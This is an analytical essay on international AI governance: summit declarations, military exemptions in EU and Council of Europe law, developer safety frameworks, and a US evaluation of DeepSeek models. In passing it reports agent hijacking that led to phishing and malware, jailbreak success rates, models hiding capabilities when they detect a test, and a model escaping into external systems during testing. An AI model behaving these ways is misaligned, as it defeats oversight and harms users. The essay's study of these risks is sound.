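China signed neither Seoul text. Of the five, only the Bletchley Declaration both has China's signature and mentions catastrophic harm, but it is vaguer, since it names biotechnology as a worrying field and does not mention weapons. It also allows governments to classify risks according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", so China can keep subversion on its list of risks and any other signatory can add whatever its own law requires. That is close to what supporters of a common core propose, but it also meant that a government could sign without giving anything up.

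Human rights language has been less of an obstacle to agreement than one might expect. China accepted the phrase "human rights" in the Bletchley and Paris texts, presumably because neither required it to adopt anyone else's interpretation.

The last two summits are harder to reconcile with this position. The Paris statement praises the earlier summits' work on safety, but the only risks it names for future work are those to the integrity of information. The United States and Britain refused to sign it, ThePrint reported. A year later both signed the New Delhi declaration, whose section on "secure and trusted AI" recommends voluntary measures led by industry and mentions neither weapons nor loss of control. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the declaration as nonbinding and said the summit produced few firm commitments.

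When diplomats in New Delhi removed contentious material from their text, they also removed catastrophe prevention, which suggests that governments do not all agree on it. They kept "national sovereignty", which is itself political. The United States signed the text, although its delegation in New Delhi, led by Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance of AI. In the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios defines "real AI sovereignty" as owning and using the best technology for the benefit of one's people, and offers American products for that purpose. The Chinese government, which objects to American control over chips, probably meant something different by "sovereignty".

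Catastrophe prevention seems to be widely accepted but not widely seen as urgent, so governments may leave a danger out of a declaration because they have more pressing concerns, not because they doubt it. India had organised its summit around access, skills and growth. Governments showed similar priorities when organisers of a July 2026 United Nations meeting on AI governance gathered more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A finance minister in a country without a frontier developer can do little about an AI that escapes human control, but can do something about computers and training.

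The United Nations has not avoided the subject of democracy either. Its scientific panel on AI, co-chaired by Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, published a preliminary report that month covering seven fields, including "human rights, information and democracy", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Researchers can study how AI affects elections without asking every member state to hold elections. Commenting on the release, Bengio said science could not yet rule out catastrophe.

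### Who may hold the dangerous capability

The main objection to treating catastrophe prevention as politically neutral is that people can agree that an attack on a power grid would be terrible and still disagree about who should be allowed to have the means to carry one out. The wording of the scientists' and ministers' statements supports this objection.

The scientists in Beijing ruled out AI that would help "actors" design weapons of mass destruction, a term that covers defence ministries as well as terrorist groups. Two months later, the ministers in Seoul mentioned only "non-state actors". The scientists used similar language in London in 2026, warning that non-state actors with very little technical skill would have some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).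 The remedies in Tsinghua's summary, such as protecting infrastructure and strengthening safeguards on frontier models, would not require any state to give up its capabilities.

This difference in wording matters less for biological and chemical weapons, because treaties already forbid states to possess them, and the ministers in Seoul cited both treaties. No comparable treaty bans offensive cyber tools. A rule that keeps these tools from criminals but lets governments have them protects many people. It also preserves the advantage of the most advanced states, which makes it a political commitment even if the drafters were thinking only of criminals.

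Officials in rival countries can also fear the same danger but want different remedies. In June 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, warned that frontier AI would transform cyberattacks within months. The American Conservative's *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI* reported their concern that "adversaries" might develop attacks on Western governments and companies. Security specialists use that word for criminals as well as states, so the agencies did not necessarily mean China. But China's minister of state security described the same danger three months later and used an American model, Claude Mythos, as his example. Each side could reasonably respond by building better cyber weapons.

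Governments seem more likely to agree about loss of control, because an AI that obeys nobody is of no use to any of them. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the American Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes President Xi Jinping's call, at a conference that year, to keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control". MIRI collected such statements to show that China is willing to cooperate, so the selection is favourable. Still, the chair's statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026), which China hosted, says that AI must always remain "under human control".

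That phrase doesn't specify which humans. Beijing's answer is the Party, which Sheehan and Singer say fears AI escaping "the party's" control. The first IDAIS statement is similarly ambiguous. According to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, its signatories warned that even AI systems that behave as intended could "destabilize or disempower existing institutions". An American reader might think of Congress and the courts, and a Chinese official of the Party. Both could sign that sentence in good faith while wanting to protect institutions that the other would be glad to see changed.

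Technical research does not remove the ambiguity. The Singapore Consensus defines *validation* as making sure a system meets the needs of "the user, developer, or society", and these can conflict. A Chinese developer needs its chatbot to pass the test on subversion, while a user in Xinjiang may need an honest answer about Uyghur culture. Better methods for making a model follow its instructions would help a censor as much as a hospital that wants accurate advice. The methods are still worth having, because a model that follows nobody's instructions would be dangerous to both.

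Catastrophe-only safety also has a drawback that its supporters seldom discuss. A list of catastrophes that every government must accept cannot include harms that some governments intend. Automated repression is the obvious example. Anthropic and researchers at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute both treat it as a grave danger, and it could affect hundreds of millions of people, but a government that practises it will not agree to call it a catastrophe. China may cooperate on biological weapons only if repression is left off the list. That bargain can be sensible, but it harms people under surveillance more than the diplomats who negotiate it.

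### Who would check

The scientists recognized early that a promise not to build something is of little use if nobody can tell whether the other side is keeping it. In Beijing they proposed that governments register AI models and training runs above a certain size or level of ability. Each country would regulate its own developers, but its rules would be subject to an international audit against a global standard, and countries that failed would lose access to global markets. The Venice statement also linked market access to compliance and called for emergency plans, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. In Shanghai the group asked for red lines that outsiders could verify and an international body to coordinate the work.

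This answer is coherent, but it makes the subject political again. The auditors would decide whether American or Chinese companies could sell their models abroad, so both governments would care a great deal about who appointed them. Governments would also have to give inspectors access to their most valuable technology. Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that AI cannot lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralized control", so he would find it hard to accept an international audit with power over trade.

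The Singapore contributors, who put policy outside their scope, suggest that engineers could make inspection less intrusive. They want research on hardware that would let companies "or even state actors" prove that they are keeping a commitment without exposing proprietary information. For example, a chip might certify how much computation a training run used and reveal nothing else about the model. Such hardware is still a research priority, and inspectors cannot use it yet. It would reduce the need for trust between rivals, although someone would still have to design it and convince the other side that it had no back door.

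The summits have not dealt with the capabilities that rivals would most want to inspect. A note attached to one copy of the Paris AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) limits the statement to civil uses of AI and describes this as the approach of the earlier summits too.

### What a partial agreement can do

Supporters can concede most of this and still defend a more modest version of their view. Government experts can measure a capability before governments settle who may hold it, and governments can warn each other about accidents without a world inspectorate.

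Tests are the clearest example. In an *uplift study*, researchers measure how much an AI model adds to what an attacker could already do. They might give one group of volunteers a model and another an ordinary search engine, ask both to do a harmless laboratory task that resembles a step in making a pathogen, and compare the results. A Chinese and an American laboratory that followed the same procedure should get roughly the same answer. That is not true of the test questions about Taiwan in the Chinese supplement, or of an American procurement officer's search for "ideological content", because what counts as a pass in those cases depends on the examiner's politics.

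The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, and Concordia AI have set up a working group on how to test AI models for dangerous biological abilities. Its experts come from organisations in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States, according to NTI's *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*. NTI also issued a joint statement on biosecurity with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, after American and Chinese experts met in Beijing in November 2025. These unofficial channels can improve tests but cannot require any developer to run them.

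Rivals also face the same technical problems. A model that recognises a test may hide what it can do, and the Singapore contributors report that this is now a major practical challenge for safety testing. An American laboratory that finds a way to detect this behaviour loses little by sharing the method with a Chinese one, and Americans would be safer if Chinese developers used it. The contributors also want tests in many languages, which would address part of Okolo's complaint about English-only benchmarks.

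Sharing is harder when a test measures something useful to an army. A good test of a model's skill at cyberattack can also be used to train that skill, and a rival could learn from a detailed score how far ahead or behind it was. The comparison with Boeing and Airbus does not hold here, because neither company builds airliners to attack the other's. The Singapore contributors partly allow for this, since they claim only that safety research is *often* an area of mutual interest and make an exception for sensitive intellectual property. They still list agreed risk thresholds as something competitors could share. But governments that agree on when a model has become dangerous may still disagree about whether its developer should then withhold it from everyone or offer it to their own security agencies.

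Incident reporting requires even less of governments. If criminals in one country use a model to attack hospitals, other countries need to know which safeguard failed and how to repair it, and they can use that information whatever they think of the government that sent it. The Singapore contributors recommend shared reporting of serious cyber incidents that involve AI, and point out that one well-publicised accident can damage confidence in the technology worldwide. Even a secretive government therefore has some reason to take part. It will probably report accidents and crimes more readily than its own intelligence services' actions, so a shared register would be least complete for attacks by states.

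## Whether exempting military and intelligence uses is a political choice

A criminal and an army could use the same AI model to shut down a power station. Western laws, safety reports and company policies deal mainly with the criminal. Critics take this as evidence that Western AI safety protects governments as well as people, while defenders reply that armies and intelligence agencies already have their own rules. Judging that reply requires knowing exactly what each text exempts and which other rules cover the same harm.

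### What two European laws exempt

The EU's AI Act is the broadest binding law on AI in the West. Its Article 2(3), as given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, does not affect member states' powers over national security. It also exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of body is involved. A private contractor that sorts intercepted messages for an intelligence service is therefore exempt, just as the service is.

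The scope of the exemption depends largely on the word "exclusively". According to the explanatory passage in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, a system built for an army comes under the Act if the police later use it. A company that sells one system for both military and civilian purposes must make it comply, although the army's own use remains exempt.

Extending the exemption from military uses to national security was a choice made during the negotiations. The European Commission first proposed to exempt only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", according to *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022), a briefing by the campaign group ECNL. National governments wanted national security exempt too, and they secured it. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, a legal analysis published on Verfassungsblog, argues that the final wording contravenes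 earlier EU case law. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that a government could not exempt a telephone company's data duties from EU law simply by citing national security.

The other European text, the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), is a treaty on AI and human rights. The Council is separate from the EU and has more members. Article 3 excludes national defence altogether. Governments also do not have to apply the treaty to national security work, but on the understanding that they still obey international human rights law and respect democratic institutions. According to the drafters' notes, any interference with rights must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate, and ordinary police work stays within the treaty.

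Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a "blanket exemption". That is too strong, because the conditions are real, but they come from older treaties. The exemption frees a government from every new duty in this convention, such as the duties to assess an AI system's risks and to give people enough information to contest its decisions.

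The drafters copied the exclusion of defence from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps the whole organisation out of defence, so the exclusion has nothing to do with AI. The treaty also has little practical force so far. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). The EU ratified it in May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but that summer the Dutch government's treaty database listed no date of entry into force beside the EU's name (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

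### What the official scientists study

The first two versions of the international scientific report that Bengio chairs explicitly excluded military uses of *narrow* AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) and *International AI Safety Report* (2025) both left these uses out because other forums deal with them. The 2025 edition gave lethal autonomous weapons as its example.

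That was a reasonable division of labour when armies mostly used specialised software, but they now also use general-purpose models, which are the report's subject. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe criminals and "state-associated attackers" who use AI in cyber operations, but their list of risks has no heading for a government's own forces relying on such a model. Nothing suggests that governments forced them to leave this out. The writers controlled the content, although the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) make openness subject to official secrecy and Britain's AI Security Institute helps run the secretariat. Other researchers make the same choice. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) calls military applications an important part of AI safety governance but leaves them out, "in keeping with its research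 focus".

The British and American testing institutes are different, because national security is central to their work. When Britain renamed its institute in 2025, the government announced a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. The American institute, CAISI, has instructions to lead unclassified evaluations of risks to national security and to work with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Neither institute has a public mandate to test whether its own country's military AI is safe, though some of that work may happen in secret elsewhere.

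### Whom the developers have in mind

None of the three best-known frontier safety frameworks has a clause exempting governments. They are limited instead by the kind of user the developers had in mind when they wrote the thresholds.

| Framework | Who would gain the dangerous ability | Models made only for a government |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | For chemical and biological weapons, people with basic technical training, or a team with millions of dollars | Public risk reports must cover publicly deployed models and some internal ones; it is unclear whether either group includes them |
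| OpenAI, April 2025 | For biological and chemical weapons, novices and then experts; for cyberattacks, anyone | Covered if OpenAI plans to deploy a frontier model outside the company |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | For weapons of mass destruction, actors with low to medium resources | Reviews come before outside launches, with no special rule for governments |

A large state weapons programme has far more money and expertise than most of these users. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs", according to Anthropic's (2026) version history. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead describes a well-resourced team of a kind realistic for "real-world threat actors", a term a company is unlikely to apply to its own government's laboratory.

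As with the Seoul ministers' wording about non-state actors, this matters mainly for cyberattacks, since no treaty bans the tools for them. OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks depends on what the model can do, not on who uses it, so in principle it applies to state customers too. But OpenAI can meet its safeguard requirements partly by limiting access to users it trusts, presumably including a government that has hired the company. Anthropic's four thresholds don't include cyberattacks.

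Two of them do apply to governments in other ways. One concerns AI that might sabotage the people relying on it, and Anthropic expects this may come to apply to systems inside government. The other concerns AI that could automate the work of large research teams, in weapons development among other fields, and so cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". At that level, Anthropic recommends that developers show that no users, "including those backed by top-tier states", would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Read literally, this covers the US government, which is in tension with the hope in Anthropic's *2028* paper that democracies will gain a decisive lead. However, Anthropic recommends this to the whole industry and does not promise to follow it alone.

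In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national-security agencies, and said they had gone through the same safety testing as its other models. If that is still its practice, the gap is in public disclosure. Anthropic may cut material from its public risk reports for national-security reasons. Outside reviewers would see almost everything, but Anthropic requires outside review only when a model is highly capable and the public version leaves out a lot, or when the trust that oversees the company asks for it.

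All these promises are weaker than they look. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) states its main finding in its title. OpenAI was also preparing another version of the framework in August, after an unreleased model got into external systems during internal cyber testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Some developers are more direct about whom they protect. Microsoft's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), manages risks to "national security" and public safety, listing national security first.

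### From banned uses to approved customers

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. The company then deleted those words but kept a ban on using its products to develop weapons or hurt people. It said some national-security work was consistent with its mission. By December, it was working with Anduril, an American weapons company, on defences against drones.

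Anthropic kept its general restrictions and made exceptions to them. In June 2024, its *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced contracts that let selected agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns or warning of military activity. The *Usage Policy* now has a clause that lets Anthropic adapt its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. This may be sensible, since an intelligence agency and a teenager pose different risks, but outsiders cannot check Anthropic's judgment without seeing the contract.

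Meta's case is the clearest. The rules for Llama, a family of models that anyone can download, prohibit military use and espionage. In November 2024 Meta nevertheless opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors, and it later did the same for allied governments. Days before the first announcement, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an older Llama model, which Meta said was unauthorised. The two armies may have wanted the model for much the same purposes, but Meta allowed one to use it because of whose army it was. That makes the exception a political commitment, which Meta declared openly.

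Google dropped its weapons pledge in 2025. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting that Columbia University helped organise, named Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Scale AI among the companies offering their products for American national security, including for intelligence, surveillance and finding targets. It also reported a worry that companies were putting immature models into settings for which nobody had properly tested them.

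OpenAI went further in 2026 with an agreement for classified work. *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI says the deal has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including that of Anthropic, which had fallen out with the Pentagon over similar limits. The published contract wording is narrower than the red lines. It bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, and the department can rewrite its own policy. The surveillance promise covers Americans, leaving foreigners with only the protection American law provides.

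### One model in three places

Suppose an American company sells the same frontier model to three customers in an EU country. A public hospital uses it to triage emergency patients, a border agency to rate the risk posed by travellers, and an army targeting cell to suggest what to attack.

| Rules | Hospital | Border agency | Targeting cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties, such as human oversight | High-risk duties, with less public disclosure | None |
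| Council of Europe treaty, once in force | Applies | Applies, unless national security is at stake | Does not apply |
| Developer's usage policy | Standard terms | Possible limits on surveillance, which a government contract may relax | Possible limits on weapons, which a government contract may relax |
| Other law | Medical and data-protection law | Asylum, data-protection and human rights law | Humanitarian law and the army's own rules |

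For now, the hospital and the border agency are closer to the army's position than the table shows, because the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties that would apply to them until December 2027. The developer already has some duties for the model, whoever the customers are, because the military exemption covers AI *systems* and the Act deals separately with general-purpose *models*. The army may therefore benefit from safety work that the law requires for other customers.

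The border agency is the hardest case. The Act applies when an officer searches the system for people likely to overstay a visa, but not when an intelligence officer searches the same records for foreign agents. The *Verfassungsblog* analysis questions whether anyone can reliably separate national security from public security in practice. That difficulty could help travellers if a court narrows the exemption, or harm them if an agency labels ordinary policing as national security.

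The developer's terms can be stricter than the law here. In 2025, Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* described reports that American law enforcement agencies felt stifled by Anthropic's restrictions on surveillance. A company's policy could therefore partly protect a traveller, but the company can change that policy without any parliament's approval.

### Nuclear engineers and AI developers

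An army exempt from civilian AI law might still be careful with AI. Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that armies are becoming less careful, and that the language of AI safety has helped make this respectable. Both work at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry.

The argument starts from Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later pioneered risk analysis. Starr thought engineers should measure how dangerous a technology is, and society should decide how much danger to accept. That decision sets a *risk threshold*, a level of risk above which somebody has to act. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the ordinary risks of daily life, and a design target at least a thousand times lower.

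Engineers express similar requirements for protective equipment as *safety integrity levels*. At level 1, the lowest, a device fails between once in 10 and once in 100 times that it is needed. At level 4, it fails between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 times. Khlaaf and West don't place any AI model on this scale, but a rough comparison is possible. In the CAISI test mentioned earlier, American models complied with 8 percent of malicious requests when testers attacked their safeguards, which would put those safeguards at level 1. The comparison is a little unfair, because a pressure valve doesn't have to withstand attackers who keep inventing new methods.

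They find nothing like these thresholds in the developers' frameworks. A claim that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" gives no probability and does not define catastrophe. They also object to how developers use engineering terms. A *safety case* is traditionally an evidence-based argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular job, judged against an existing threshold. Google DeepMind's framework used the term for something that helps to set that threshold. They criticize general tests of a model on similar grounds, since aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design, not vehicles in general. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) makes a related criticism of the international scientific report, arguing that a reliable system is not necessarily safe.

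They criticised the 2023 version of Anthropic's policy. In the current version, Anthropic still asks developers for "a strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely, without giving a number, and admits that developers may disagree about what good risk assessment is. It wants outside bodies to eventually decide which arguments are adequate, which is closer to Starr's division of labour.

### Why weaker standards could hurt the army itself

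Khlaaf and West base much of their case on the interests of American defence. Foundation models (the large general models behind chatbots) are vulnerable to attacks that older military software did not face. An enemy can plant corrupted text on websites that developers use for training, and a model's military version may share this flaw with its commercial one. The US Navy's chief information officer warned that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use.

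A model may also fail in situations unlike its training data, which are common in war. They cite Israel's use of AI in Gaza, where models transcribed and translated intercepted Arabic, which such models have handled notably less accurately, and the results fed into other systems that recommended targets. Errors accumulate across these steps. Hypothetically, if translation, identification and location were each right 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, all three would be right only about 86 percent of the time. Another Israeli algorithm estimated the number of civilians near a target from mobile phone data, which missed people whose phones were switched off and children who had none.

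Familiar words can make this worse, because an officer who hears that a model has a "safety case" and has passed "red-teaming" may assume it meets the usual military standard. Khlaaf and West fear that low standards will then spread to civilian life, because military and civilian engineers copy each other's rules.

Some of this now looks outdated. They describe the dangerous capabilities that developers test for as speculative, and doubt that AI has had any definable success in warfare. That is hard to maintain about cyberattacks now that Claude Mythos Preview has helped Firefox's makers find and fix so many bugs. A test of what a model can do for an attacker is useful even if it doesn't measure whether the model can tell a tank from a school bus, and armies need both kinds of test.

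Their evidence that AI developers' approach to safety has replaced established safety standards is also thin. It is mainly that a Pentagon task force on generative AI took the developers' approach, and that a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation" then replaced the task force. Little about that unit's testing is public. The Pentagon's general standard for system safety still existed when they wrote, and a developer's framework cannot repeal it.

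Khlaaf and West also leave out the harm that delay can cause. A general might accept a less reliable system if the enemy already had one and soldiers would die without it. Starr's method allows for this, since it weighs benefits against risks, but somebody other than the seller should do the weighing. This point about who decides is the strongest part of their paper. Starr thought it was a sign of autocracy when technical experts set the number of deaths a society should accept. Khlaaf and West apply this to American developers who say they are helping democracies to stay ahead. That is a fair criticism of a policy that leaves the choice to the companies, though the policy doesn't make the United States an autocracy.

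### Do the other rules cover the same harms?

Defenders of the exemptions give four main reasons, of which the legal one is valid but limited. The EU's treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, so the EU could not have written a code for their armies. This does not explain why private contractors should also be exempt, or why the member states have not all published their own codes. It also does not justify the exemptions in American companies' policies, which those companies are free to write as they like.

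The recital to the AI Act also calls public international law the "more appropriate" framework for military AI. Humanitarian law, the part that governs armed conflict, requires commanders to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid excessive civilian harm, and serious breaches can be war crimes. It is less partial than most AI law in one respect, because it protects enemy civilians. But it applies only in armed conflict, so it does not cover an intelligence service that reads people's messages in peacetime. It also sets no maximum failure rate for software. Many states must review new weapons before using them, but a program that only recommends targets may not count as a weapon.

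Military rules have a similar gap. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires rigorous testing and designs that let people exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force. But it doesn't cover every program that advises the person firing a weapon. A tired officer who approves a machine's suggestions every few seconds may satisfy the directive without exercising much judgment.

Secrecy is a good reason to withhold a test's results, which an enemy could learn from, but not to skip the test. Governments have long inspected nuclear weapons in secret, and they could give cleared inspectors the same access to AI, though outsiders can't tell whether they do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found exemptions like the EU's across its sample. It left defence out of its own count on the grounds that governments often regulate military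 AI through unpublished documents, whose absence from the public record "cannot be distinguished from non-existence".

Loss of control is the largest gap. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that military AI will probably have the same weaknesses as other AI, and that traditional arms control is not ready for them. A model that pursues goals nobody gave it would be at least as dangerous on a military network as in an office. Humanitarian law was written for human commanders and offers little guidance on AI systems that no longer obey them.

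### Whose armies are exempt

China's rules leave out the armed forces too. Its standard for generative AI covers only services offered to the public, and two broader laws are more explicit. The Data Security Law makes the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, responsible for protecting military data, and the Cybersecurity Law does the same for military networks. The commission does not have to publish the measures it adopts.

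Governments have made the same division at the United Nations. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which set up the scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, limits both to "the non-military domain". The Assembly adopted the text without a vote, so neither China nor the United States forced a recorded vote on it. This counts against the idea that the exemption is peculiarly Western. It also gives the symmetry claim some support, because governments on both sides keep their own forces out of rules they apply to others.

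These exemptions don't all favour the same people. The AI Act exempts systems by purpose, so an Indian or Brazilian arms company that sells to a European army benefits as much as a French one. That favours states over the people they watch or fight, but not one alliance over another. Meta's exception for Llama depends on the customer's nationality, as do the American contracts with Anthropic and OpenAI, so these companies chose a side. That may be the right choice if one accepts the argument that democracies need to lead, but "safety" alone does not justify it.

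The UN has a second track for military AI. The General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* covers systems from design to retirement, and it excludes civilian AI just as the other resolution excludes military AI. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, and still have no treaty on them. They also disagree about where the border between the two tracks lies. UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, found that states define the "military domain" differently. If a civilian agency buys a commercial model to find weaknesses in foreign computer networks and passes what it finds to the army, one government could assign the work to the military track, another could assign it to the civilian track, and a third could reasonably claim that it belongs to neither.

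## Whether naming adversary states belongs in safety tests and access rules

CAISI, the American testing body, has no public mandate to check American military AI, but the AI Action Plan instructs it to test Chinese models. Testing these models is the most technical form of adversary naming because it produces scores. Some of the scores would mean the same thing for a model from any country, while others make sense only to someone who already regards China as the danger.

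### CAISI's test of DeepSeek

CAISI published its evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4), according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

| Measure | Result | Valid for a model from any country? |
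|---|---|---|
| Capability, on tasks such as software engineering and cyberattack | The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark | Yes |
| Cost of similar performance | One American model cost 35 percent less on average than V3.1 | Yes |
| Hijacking: whether an AI agent follows malicious instructions that divert it from the user's task | R1-0528 was 12 times more likely to do so than American frontier models | Yes |
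| Jailbreaking: whether a model answers overtly malicious requests when testers use a common trick to defeat its safeguards | R1-0528 answered 94 percent, the American reference models 8 percent | Yes |
| Repeating inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek models repeated four times as many as American ones | No |
| Adoption | Downloads of DeepSeek models rose nearly 1,000 percent from January 2025 | The count is, but treating the rise as a risk depends on origin |

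The two security tests are the most useful. Hijacked agents in the simulation sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details, which should concern a hospital in China as much as one in the United States. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, DeepSeek's V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48 percent of hijacking attempts in one set of tests, and the leading American model produced them in none.

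The jailbreaking gap is too large to dismiss, but it doesn't show that nationality is the cause. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, whereas most of the American ones run on their developers' servers, where the developer can add filters. The fairest American comparison is gpt-oss, which is also free to download, but NIST's summary gives only a single combined figure for all the American reference models.

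In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford, who builds AI models without the usual restrictions, complained that CAISI's evaluation compared DeepSeek with no other open models. This is wrong, because CAISI included gpt-oss, but one American open model gives little basis for separating the effect of openness from the effect of nationality. Hartford also attributed DeepSeek's weakness to lower spending on safety training, which is plausible and would apply to a poorly funded company in any country.

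Capability and cost are fair measures to apply to any country's models, but they do not measure safety. A model that is better at cyberattacks is, if anything, more dangerous. The report covers capability and cost because the government also asked CAISI to assess the state of international competition. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the result an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had included no French or Canadian models, so its results could not support a conclusion about foreign AI in general.

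Hartford calls the whole exercise politics disguised as science, but "disguised" doesn't fit well because the instructions and Lutnick's remarks are both public. A better criticism is that CAISI combined a security test with a trade comparison, so a hurried reader will take "lags in performance, cost, security and adoption" as a single finding about safety.

### The measure of Party narratives

Daily Security Review reports that CAISI asked 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations for this test. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) puts V3.1's rate of Party narratives at 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models. The difference is real, but "four times as many" makes it sound larger than these rates do.

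In November 2025 CAISI ran a longer list of questions on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. It reported a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of Party talking points that a model agrees with. Kimi's score was about 26 percent in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. The new definition doesn't mention inaccuracy, although some talking points are true, such as that China has the world's longest high-speed railway network. Agreeing with a true point could therefore raise a model's score, unless CAISI leaves such points off its list, which the definition doesn't require.

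It also matters where the censorship happens. The German broadcaster DW asked DeepSeek's chatbot about Taiwan in two languages. In Chinese, the chatbot gave the Party's position that there is only one sovereign state named China. In English, it wrote 662 words describing Taiwan as independent in practice, then deleted them within seconds and proposed another subject. The deletion suggests a filter outside the model, which a company running a downloaded copy would not inherit. CAISI ran the models itself, so its scores measure the slant that such a company would inherit. Hartford rightly insists on the same distinction for privacy, since DeepSeek's own service sends users' questions to China, while a downloaded copy need not send them anywhere.

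Accuracy on political questions is reasonable to test, because a false answer can harm anyone who relies on it. The question list ties this test to one state. CAISI drew the list from one government's claims and used American models as the reference, so an American model could repeat every false statement Washington has made about its own wars and still score zero. Hartford also raised this objection, which is his best.

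### A Chinese test of an American model

Suppose a Chinese agency copied CAISI's method. It would write 190 questions about American history, politics and foreign relations. These might cover the evidence for invading Iraq in 2003, civilian deaths from drone strikes, and the reasons for restricting chip exports. The agency would list what the US government has said on each question, put the questions to GPT and Claude models in English and Chinese, and use DeepSeek's score as the reference.

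American models would probably do well on questions about Iraq. American newspapers and official inquiries have published the evidence that the government was wrong, and no law requires a chatbot to defend the government. Answers about chip export controls are harder to score. A model that said the controls protect national security would be repeating an American talking point, and an examiner in Beijing would mark it as misleading. The agency could make American models look as obedient to their government as it liked by including more questions like this. CAISI has the same freedom when it chooses questions about Taiwan.

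Evaluators could build a version of the test that favours neither side by taking false claims from several governments, using only claims that the evidence settles, and putting all of them to every model. They would then compare how often a model repeats its own government's false claims with how often it repeats other governments'. For example, if a model repeated 12 percent of its own government's false claims and 3 percent of other governments', the nine-point gap would suggest a national slant. If it repeated 12 percent of each, that would suggest a general tendency to repeat false claims. CAISI's test can't be used to distinguish these cases because it includes the claims of only one government.

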